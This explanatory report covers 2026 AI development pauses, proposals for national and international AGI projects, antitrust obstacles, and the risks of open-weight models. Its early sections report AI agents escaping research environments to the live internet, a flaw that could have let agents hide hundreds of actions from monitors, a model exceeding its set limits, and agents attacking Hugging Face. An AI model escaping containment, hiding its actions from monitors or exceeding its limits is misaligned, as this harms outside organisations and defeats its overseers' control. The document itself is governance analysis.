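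For a few weeks that summer, the whole industry seemed to slow down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But he pointed out that the AI companies had not formally agreed to slow down. Meta and SpaceXAI kept releasing models, so the comparison fits only the companies at the very front.

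Anthropic described its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post dated 31 August. It suspended only the riskier of its training environments, which are simulated tasks in which models practise. The day after the post, it released Claude Fable 5.1.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. The company said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

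The public learned all this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That was 22 days after OpenAI had ended its 11-day pause. A rival willing to pause for as long as OpenAI did would not have known when to resume. METR and Redwood had meanwhile reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

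On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was also shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it. Cancelling a release probably costs a company more than an 11-day pause, since the company loses sales and may lose customers to competitors. But cancelling a release would not prevent another accident like the one at Hugging Face, which involved a model that OpenAI was using only internally.

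### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that a company will hold back without an accident forcing it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei explaining that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights before training its next model. The company delayed pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data.

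According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from improving its models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects have continued, which will make up some of the lost time. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help improve later models.

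Anthropic's six-week delay was a real sacrifice. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that means three months, Anthropic gave up nearly half of a typical lead, while OpenAI's 11 days in September were about an eighth of one. According to Transformer's description of Anthropic's own policy, it would not have required the delay, because Anthropic did not claim a long lead.

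But Anthropic was also in an unusually good position to wait. Its shares had started trading 11 days before Amodei announced the delay, and the listing had left it with plenty of cash. A company about to run out of money might have decided differently. Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that the training would otherwise have started in November, because Anthropic had not published a schedule.

### The call to pace the frontier

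By August, employees of AI companies were calling for slower development in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over huge numbers of computers across the internet.

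He proposed three steps. Each leading company would let independent evaluators check its safety practices during training, with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

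Amodei was not asking anyone to stop training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Current models are much more useful for that research, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would leave the companies with powerful systems that outsiders could not see. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over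 safety and security concerns.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI.

OpenAI's quick promise to take in evaluators somewhat supports Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be more responsible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how he thinks this works. When people choose Anthropic over another employer because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the company they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, that company almost always becomes more interested in the practice. Competition for staff could therefore make developers more careful, even while they hurry to win customers.

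Rivals can copy the use of evaluators more easily than a delay, though, because evaluators don't slow a company much. Even so, thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to influence others, which pushes everyone to develop more capable AI faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

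### How much did the companies give up?

It's hard to tell how much of this restraint was a sacrifice for other people's safety. After the Hugging Face attack, even a purely selfish company might have paused for two weeks to repair its test environments, since another break-in could bring lawsuits, investigations and angry customers. OpenAI's September pause also followed an escape from its controls. The November delay had no such trigger, but it came just after voters elected a Congress more likely to regulate AI companies.

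The companies that paused were among the leaders. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader slows down for a while if the danger is high enough, even if its rival never does. The model is less informative about companies that have fallen behind, and there is little evidence about them from 2026. Meta's delay of a Muse model is one example of such a company slowing down, but Zuckerberg mentioned it while arguing that the industry did not need to slow down.

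Almost everything known about the pauses comes from the companies themselves. They chose which runs to call their largest and which work to count as safety research. Embedded evaluators could check such claims in future, if they had enough access and could publish what they found.

The pauses did not stop new products either. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Companies usually train a model months before selling it, so a pause in August or September would mostly delay later releases, and customers and rivals would hardly have noticed it at the time.

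The companies' statements suggest they wanted to slow down more than they did. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and Anthropic's delay amounts to less than a month and a half. The comparison is inexact because he wanted slower progress over a long period, not a single stop. But he also argued that coordination would let companies take that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company acting alone would sacrifice it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the September pause as a real competitive disadvantage, which the company accepted without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

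Both leading companies paused and survived, so competition does not make restraint impossible. But it probably makes pauses shorter than the companies' leaders think is safe. Those leaders have an interest in saying that competition has this effect, because an industry-wide limit would protect the companies already in front. Still, Anthropic at least accepted the burden of a six-week pause before anyone else agreed to share it.

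### What players do in simulated races

One year of real events gives very few cases, so researchers have also studied simulated races. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* run over four years. Players act as governments and AI companies, and decide how to develop and regulate increasingly powerful systems.

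Races tended to make the simulated world less stable, and cooperation between countries was important for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Company and national interests were hard to reconcile, and cybersecurity mattered a great deal. An unexpected crisis could dramatically change the course of a game. That resembles what happened after July 2026, when one attack persuaded longtime competitors to discuss slowing down.

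These findings are weak evidence about how real companies behave. They come from the impressions of the people who ran the games, not from a controlled experiment. The designers decided how dangerous haste would be, and players faced no real consequences for causing a catastrophe, whereas a chief executive has shareholders, employees and perhaps a fortune at stake. The games are more useful for finding problems that negotiators might overlook, such as how to preserve an agreement after someone steals model weights, than for estimating how likely companies are to cooperate.

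### Could companies legally agree to slow down?

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit output, and a deal between OpenAI and Anthropic to train fewer or weaker models could look very much like one.

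An agreement among AI companies to slow down might break antitrust law even if it was meant to protect the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to compete on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court ruled against the association and refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. There is good reason to be suspicious of agreements to slow down, because they can keep safer products off the market as well as dangerous ones. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that would reduce air pollution, and they settled the case.

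Companies may still slow down separately, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. They can also usually share information about accidents and help write safety standards, as long as they don't use the standards to shut out competitors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's view that companies should work on common standards while they wait for laws, with evaluators verifying that everyone complies.

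A public offer to pause if a rival does is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its managers told investors on a conference call that it would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, although the two companies had made no agreement. An offer about AI safety would have a better justification, but a company's lawyers might still advise against it. This is unfortunate, because two companies in a stag hunt need this kind of conditional promise.

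The companies have asked the government for a broad exemption, but a narrower legal route already exists. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors when he finds a threat to national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust lawsuits. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Nobody has used it to slow a technology, and a court might doubt that it covers that purpose.

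A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't have to make a deal with each other. In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress for such limits, including speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI. Trump, who would have to sign the law or approve a voluntary agreement, has so far rejected a slowdown.

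## Would a single national or international project be safer than rival developers?

A legal limit on AI training would slow OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but leave them competing. A centralised project would replace them with one national or international effort, with no domestic rival pushing it to hurry. It would also put the most capable AI systems under one management, and other countries might see the project as a threat.

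### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to reach superintelligence before China, but he doesn't trust companies to do it alone. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness (2024), he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies could remain private contractors, like Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and sell civilian products once the most dangerous period was over.

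Aschenbrenner calls this a prediction more than a recommendation, and it's too early to say whether he was right. The US government became much more involved in AI in 2026, but in September Trump ruled out nationalising the leading companies.

One of Aschenbrenner's reasons is that companies can't stop China from stealing their models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains why they would struggle. To keep out a state's spies, a company may have to run intrusive checks on employees' finances and families, and make them work in windowless rooms without personal phones. A company that imposed such rules alone would lose staff to its rivals, and American law doesn't let it turn away non-citizens unless the government requires it to. But the government could impose the same rules on several companies without merging them.

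Aschenbrenner also thinks that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He trusts courts, elections and military tradition more than the special boards of AI companies, which "collapsed the first time they were tested". The comparison with nuclear weapons supports state command of military AI, but it lends less support to a state monopoly on all AI, since private companies own most American nuclear power stations. He could answer that military and civilian uses of superintelligence are harder to separate, because the same model might run a factory and design a weapon.

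Aschenbrenner's third reason is that regulation would be too slow if AI started improving itself and the situation changed every week. He imagines a leader who has ambiguous safety results and wants a three-month delay, but learns that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. A president would be under at least as much pressure as a company to keep going, and Aschenbrenner isn't confident that the government would handle it well.

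### Would one project race less?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude, very tentatively, that centralising Western AGI development would do more harm than good. They accept that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but think regulation could achieve much of the same effect. They also think competition has some benefits for safety, since rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

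The United States has not adopted the regulation that supporters of separate AI companies hoped for, and the main commitments there in 2026 were voluntary. This weakens the case for keeping the companies separate, but it adds little to the case for merging them, because the government that failed to regulate them would run the merged project.

The effect on China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its chips, it might move faster, gain a longer lead and have more time to stop for safety work. But China could pool its chips too. Suppose American companies are 30 months from AGI and Chinese companies are 39 months away, a lead of nine months. A merger that made the Americans 20 percent faster would bring them to AGI in 25 months and increase their lead to 14 months. If China also became 20 percent faster, it would need 32.5 months, and the lead would shrink to 7.5 months. These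 numbers are invented, but the lead shrinks whenever both sides speed up by the same proportion from the start.

Hadshar and Davidson add that a merged project might be slower, because it would have more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. Using a long lead to pause development might also be politically hard if the project's whole purpose was to beat China.

### Theft and the concentration of power

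Theft would probably be less likely with one project than with several. If three companies each had an independent 10 percent chance of having their best model stolen each year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. A single project with the same defences would have a 10 percent chance, and it could afford better defences. Hadshar and Davidson are less sure of this advantage because spies would try harder to steal from a single project, and because a very large project would have many employees and buildings to protect. But on these numbers, the extra attacks would have to nearly triple the single project's risk to cancel the benefit.

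On balance, Hadshar and Davidson oppose centralisation because it would concentrate power. When there are several companies, experts at one can expose wrongdoing at another, and each has to sell its best systems to keep up. A single project could keep its best system for itself and a few officials, which would make a coup easier. Congress could require the project to let private firms adapt and sell its models, and forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. But the project might ignore those rules once it was powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its products to survive.

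The case for a single project depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent. Someone who put it at 50 percent might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for a single project that could stop development.

They also dispute the common claim that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. To stop the leading developer from pulling far ahead, a government could make that company sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. The government could also let companies stay separate but require each to get a central body's approval before training a much more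 capable model. This seems better than a merger, because it would slow the race without removing the competitors who might expose an abuse of power.

### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for such a programme are also reasons against it. They granted the assumptions that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

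If both assumptions are true, China has as much reason to stop an American project as the United States has to finish it. A system that could disable China's nuclear deterrent would threaten its existence, so China might attack data centres or chip factories before the system was finished and hope the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might not realise what was at stake, which contradicts the second assumption. The United States might keep the project secret, which is hardly possible for a project that large. China might also believe it could win the race, but then the United States could not be sure of winning.

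The third possibility is closest to the present situation, because China is near enough to the lead to think it can catch up. That makes an attack less likely for now, but a close race leaves both sides less time for safety work.

Katzke and Futerman's second argument, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also make, is that AI improving fast enough to give a decisive lead would be especially hard to control. They add that a system able to defeat a superpower's army could also defeat its owner's. This shows how bad a loss of control would be, but not how likely it is, and they take no position on that. A government that thought it had almost solved control might still race. Their third argument is that the project would give its controllers unprecedented power at home, and so undermine the democracy it was supposed to defend.

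The argument is strongest when the military advantage is all or nothing. A lead might be valuable without being decisive, in which case the United States could want it badly but China might not go to war over it. Katzke and Futerman can reply that this supports keeping a general technological lead, which they don't oppose, but not a crash programme for superintelligence.

They conclude that the two countries are in a stag hunt, where cooperation depends on trust. They expect inspections to provide that trust, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. That distinction is doubtful, because companies trained the most capable systems of 2026 in ordinary commercial data centres, mostly as commercial products or prototypes for them.

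### Could rivals sabotage the project?

China could also try to sabotage an American project without starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term "mutual assured AI malfunction" for deterrence based on this threat. They present it as a situation that may soon exist, not as a call to attack anyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the possible steps, from launching cyberattacks and corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip supplies. The arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and stop it.

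Sabotage can delay a programme without causing a war. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and carried on. But Iran was much weaker than its attackers, and centrifuges have few other uses. Deciding when to sabotage an AI programme would be harder than deciding when to retaliate for a nuclear attack, because a government would have to judge how much ordinary-looking research was too much, whereas nobody could miss a nuclear attack.

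Better security could make this kind of deterrence more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. Aschenbrenner's project would have that level of security, which would protect the model from theft but leave a frightened rival with fewer peaceful ways to stop the project.

### What would a national project need?

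Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, doesn't say whether the US government should centralise AI, but sets out how it could make such a project less dangerous:

1. Technical staff report to the leadership at fixed intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. Staff who disagree with a decision can have someone argue their case anonymously.
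2. Both staff and leaders can order an emergency pause, and work stops at set checkpoints until the team has shown that it's safe to continue.
3. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, can refuse permission to train a new model.
4. Auditors check how the project handles risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
5. A foreign-affairs division follows other countries' progress and plans for crises such as the theft of a model.
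6. Another team develops ways to verify an international agreement.
7. The board limits how far AI systems may automate the project's own research.

For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, an American intelligence system that cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. But someone also has to act on the warnings, and OpenAI didn't act on the weeks of warning it had before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The board's power to refuse a training run would help more, provided the president could not dismiss its members at will.

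Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the leaders to be willing to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if they can't do it safely. This may be the hardest condition to meet. The Manhattan Project continued after the original reason for it had gone, and a project created to build AGI would have staff, contractors and politicians with a lot to lose if it stopped.

### Four international designs

An international project could limit the power of any one government and might frighten other countries less. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most ambitious version, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would make cloud companies block any other training run above about 10^24 operations. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, released in 2023, took 20 times as many, so the ban would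 cover models much weaker than today's. MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones, and would stop if it failed. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside how governments would reach such an agreement.

Others propose a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory where countries share the cost of machines too expensive for any one of them. CERN's founding treaty bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. An AGI project that followed the second rule would give every army in the world access to its discoveries, but without that rule it would lose much of what makes CERN trustworthy. Belfield thinks military uses and the risk of espionage rule out a joint project with China. CERN might still be a good model for research on AI safety, where publication does less harm.

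Belfield prefers a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies, similar to the programme that built the F-35 fighter. He compares it with private and purely national projects on seven qualities. In his judgement, it ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. He expects the partnership to make China less afraid of a surprise attack, because the United States would find it hard to persuade so many partners in secret. But an alliance of China's rivals that also controlled the supply of chips might frighten China more than one country would.

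In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project modeled on Intelsat, the international body that ran the first global network of communication satellites. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. It would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

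| | MAGIC | CERN for AI | Allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all countries, perhaps led by the United States and China | Varies; CERN's own members are mostly European | The United States, allied democracies and companies | Nine founders; others, including China, may join |
| Votes | Not specified | One per country at CERN | None; the United States decides after consulting | 52 percent for the United States, with larger majorities for major decisions |
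| Monopoly | Worldwide | No | Eventually, among its members | Among its members |
| Enforcement | A ban on large training runs, and export controls on chips | None | Access to advanced chips | Loss of AI trade for countries that build their own |
| Speed | Deliberately slow | Slow; CERN's largest machine took 14 years from approval to first use | A pilot project, then gradual growth | Fast on ordinary decisions, with pauses at dangerous points |

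### Why the Baruch Plan failed

MAGIC resembles a plan that the United States put to the United Nations in June 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen to present the plan, proposed an international authority that would own or manage uranium mines and any plant that could make bomb material. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once this system was working.

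The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order, with atomic bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before any system of control was set up. He also refused to give up the veto, since the United States and its friends had a majority at the United Nations and could have turned the authority against his country. The Soviet government also didn't want foreigners inspecting its industry. While the talks continued, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

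A fairer plan might also have failed, because Stalin was already building a bomb with the help of spies and tested it in 1949. But the dispute over who should give up its advantage first would arise again with AI. If every country joined MAGIC and stopped training on the same day, the United States would still have the best existing models. China would probably want it to delete or share them first, and the United States would want inspections before doing either.

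### What Intelsat's votes achieved

Intelsat avoided this problem because it could succeed without the Soviet Union. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States wanted a victory in the space race and did not want the telephone company AT&T to build a network that served only rich countries. The United States negotiated with a small group of allies, who signed an interim agreement in 1964.

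Votes depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent at first and never less than 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On some of these, such as budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 percent, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

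The arrangement let the United States move quickly while giving its allies a real but limited say. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969. The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for early control, and it did. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the United States' votes at 40 percent and ended the management role of COMSAT, the American company that had run the system.

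MacAskill's version would give 52 percent of the shares to the United States, 15 percent to the other eight founders together, 10 percent to all countries that follow the rules, and 23 percent to later buyers. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so four founders could block them.

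The allies' protection depends mostly on that second condition. Companies could buy some of the 23 percent but could not vote. If they bought all of it, only 77 percent of the shares would carry votes. The American 52 percent would then be 67.5 percent of the vote, just over the two-thirds required. MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the separate agreement of the founders, so under its wording the United States might be able to make even major decisions alone.

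A promise to renegotiate would also be less reliable than it was for satellites. The draft treaty calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. In the 1960s the United States needed other countries to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. A country that controlled AGI might not need their help. MacAskill therefore wants half of the data centres outside the United States, off switches that every founder can use, and encrypted model weights that take two-thirds of the founders to unlock. These would be much better guarantees than a promise, if the United States accepted them before it had AGI.

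The United States might agree to an international project to share the cost and secure its supply of chips, which depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Its allies could threaten to cut off that supply, although MacAskill admits that such threats seem unlikely today. He thinks they would become more likely if governments believed AGI was close.

### Would cooperation hand the lead to China?

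Supporters of a national race object that if a country slows down for an agreement, it gives its lead to whoever cheats or doesn't join. Cooperation is safe only if members can detect a secret project in time and outsiders gain more by respecting the agreement than by racing.

Belfield relies on chips for detection. Many steps in their supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods used in nuclear programmes has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Governments could give every advanced chip a number, keep a register of owners and audit it at random. They could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip 8,000 kilometres further away than its owner claims would take at least 53 milliseconds longer to answer. Future chips could stop working without regular permission, or block a large training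 run from starting until several countries had approved it.

None of these methods would reveal a better algorithm, and those that rely on new hardware would not cover chips already in use. China is also building its own chip industry, so control of the chip supply may not last. General Groves of the Manhattan Project overestimated how long a lack of uranium would delay the Soviet Union. He thought it might need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed the West controlled most of the world's good ore, but it took four. Control of the chip supply is still useful, but it may leave only a few years to win China's consent to an agreement.

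The other reply is to give outsiders a share of the benefits. Under MacAskill's plan, countries that stop training the most advanced models would get access to some of the project's systems, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. These countries would also divide 10 percent of the project's shares, half equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would receive a little under 1 percent of the project.

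That seems far too little to make up for abandoning its own programme. In the earlier example with two developers, each side's owners needed a quarter of the rival project before it was safe to be careful. Those numbers were invented too, but the gap is very large. China could join and buy more, though the United States would still win every ordinary vote. The promise about sovereignty may matter more to Beijing than the money, but it would also be the hardest promise to enforce against a country with superintelligence.

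Nobody has yet explained what China would accept in place of its own programme, or who would punish the United States if it broke the rules. As algorithms improved, MAGIC would lower its limit on computing power. Each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under the ban, and it's unclear how long governments would tolerate that.

Time may also be short. Intelsat's members took two years to get from an American law to an interim agreement, even though they were allies negotiating about telephone calls and television. MacAskill wants people to work out the details of an international project now, in case a sudden event changes governments' minds. The attack on Hugging Face changed what AI companies were willing to discuss within weeks, but a treaty giving allies an off switch for American data centres would take much longer to write.

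## How dangerous is AI that is openly shared or that no one controls?

Most plans for a centralised project would keep its model weights secret, and some would stop everyone else from training advanced models. One reason is that criminals might misuse AI that anyone can download. Another is that an AI system might act in ways nobody can stop. People call both "uncontrolled AI", but evidence of one danger isn't evidence of the other.

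Apertus, the free Swiss model, is uncontrolled in the sense that anyone can run and alter it, but it has no history of escaping its users. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack broke into other organisations' computers even though OpenAI had not released it to anyone. Withholding a model can keep it from terrorists, but does not stop it from breaking out of the laboratory that built it.

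These dangers can combine. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, discusses research on a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that uses an AI agent to choose how it spreads. If such a worm ran on a freely available model, no company could switch the model off. Clark thinks people may need to release defensive agents that hunt for hostile ones, as white blood cells do.

### Alexander's case against openness

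OpenAI's founders at first saw openness as protection against elite control. When they announced the organisation in December 2015, Musk told an interviewer that many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman expected that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, just as the well-behaved majority of people restrains criminals.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disagreed in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a group of well-meaning people in 1920 who fear that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world. Uranium is scarce enough for one country to monopolise, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T car parts, but any mistake in building it blows up half the planet. Focused on preventing a monopoly, they overlook this much worse danger and send instructions to every household. Within a week, both hemispheres have been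 destroyed.

In Alexander's version of the AI race, one developer wants to test a system for years and another wants to finish first. If the careful developer publishes its discoveries, the careless one can copy them and switch the system on. The least careful person in the world then sets the pace. He concluded that openness helps only if AI improves slowly and is easy to control:

| | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control |
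|---|---|---|
| AI improves slowly | Sharing keeps any one owner from becoming too powerful | A careless developer can build a dangerous system, but others may have time to respond |
| AI improves quickly | A criminal could overpower a government before it reacted | The most careless developer decides for everyone |

The top-right entry extends his argument, which concentrates on the other three cases.

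Alexander also thought people exaggerated the danger of elite control. Microsoft once seemed certain to dominate computing, but competitors overtook it, and governments can break up a company that grows too strong. Even if Google took over the world, he wrote, that would be far less bad than the likely destruction of humanity.

His trust in government is the weakest part of the essay, because a president with exclusive access to advanced AI might be the one who seizes power. He also focuses more on how bad the two outcomes are than on how likely they are, but the choice depends on both. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but if openness raised the chance of extinction by one percentage point and lowered the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 20 points, someone who thought dictatorship a tenth as bad as extinction would choose openness.

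Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, privately accepted much of Alexander's argument. Willison (2024) quotes an email in which Sutskever wrote that publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build an unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it neared its goal, and that "open" could mean sharing the benefits but not the science. In the meantime, he thought, openness was useful for recruitment.

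The condition about hardware turned out to be important. The computer scientist Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, had answered Alexander by arguing that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources. In 2026 Alexander largely accepted this. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* explains that his original objection assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who had them to compete with the leading laboratories. Today, a person who downloads a model can use it but usually lacks the data centre needed to train a better one. Alexander now describes himself as neutral on sharing models.

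### Bostrom on the short and long term

Nick Bostrom, who later proposed open global investment, distinguished several kinds of openness that Alexander had treated together. A developer can publish its code, scientific discoveries, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and each has different effects. Bostrom (2016) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that sharing is mostly good for society in the short term. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so free access lets more people benefit from work that is already finished.

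Over a somewhat longer period, openness could reduce investment, because a company earns less from an idea that its rivals can copy immediately. But companies would still have reasons to do research. They need skilled staff to understand other people's discoveries, they can profit from a short head start, and they can sell services that go with a free product. The best young researchers also prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom concludes that nobody can say in general whether a rule requiring openness would speed up progress.

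Bostrom worries that openness could intensify racing in the long term. If everyone has the same code and science, developers will be closer together when advanced AI arrives, and the winner may have no time for safety measures that cause delay. Close competition would also make it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits. He is more favourable to openness about safety techniques and goals, which he thinks is plausibly good whether the aim is to benefit the present generation or future ones.

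The race model that Bostrom published with Armstrong and Shulman in 2013 can illustrate how openness might affect the danger. Two teams that don't know their own or each other's capability face a 50 percent chance of disaster when enmity (e) and the range of skill (μ) are both 1. Each team's level of safety is proportional to μ/e, so if openness brought the teams closer together by halving μ, the chance would rise to 75 percent. If openness also halved enmity, because the losers would share in the winner's discoveries, the chance would fall back to 50 percent. On these assumptions, openness makes the race more dangerous unless it reduces enmity by at least the same proportion as the range of skill.

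### How far behind are open-weight models?

A developer that publishes open weights lets anyone download the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately and retrain it. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. The most capable models overall are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer.

The research organisation Epoch AI compares open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The British government's AI Security Institute measured the lag for hacking alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. Epoch AI lists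 its later findings in *Open-weight models*.

| Source and date | What the tests measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months; 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning from photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
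| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

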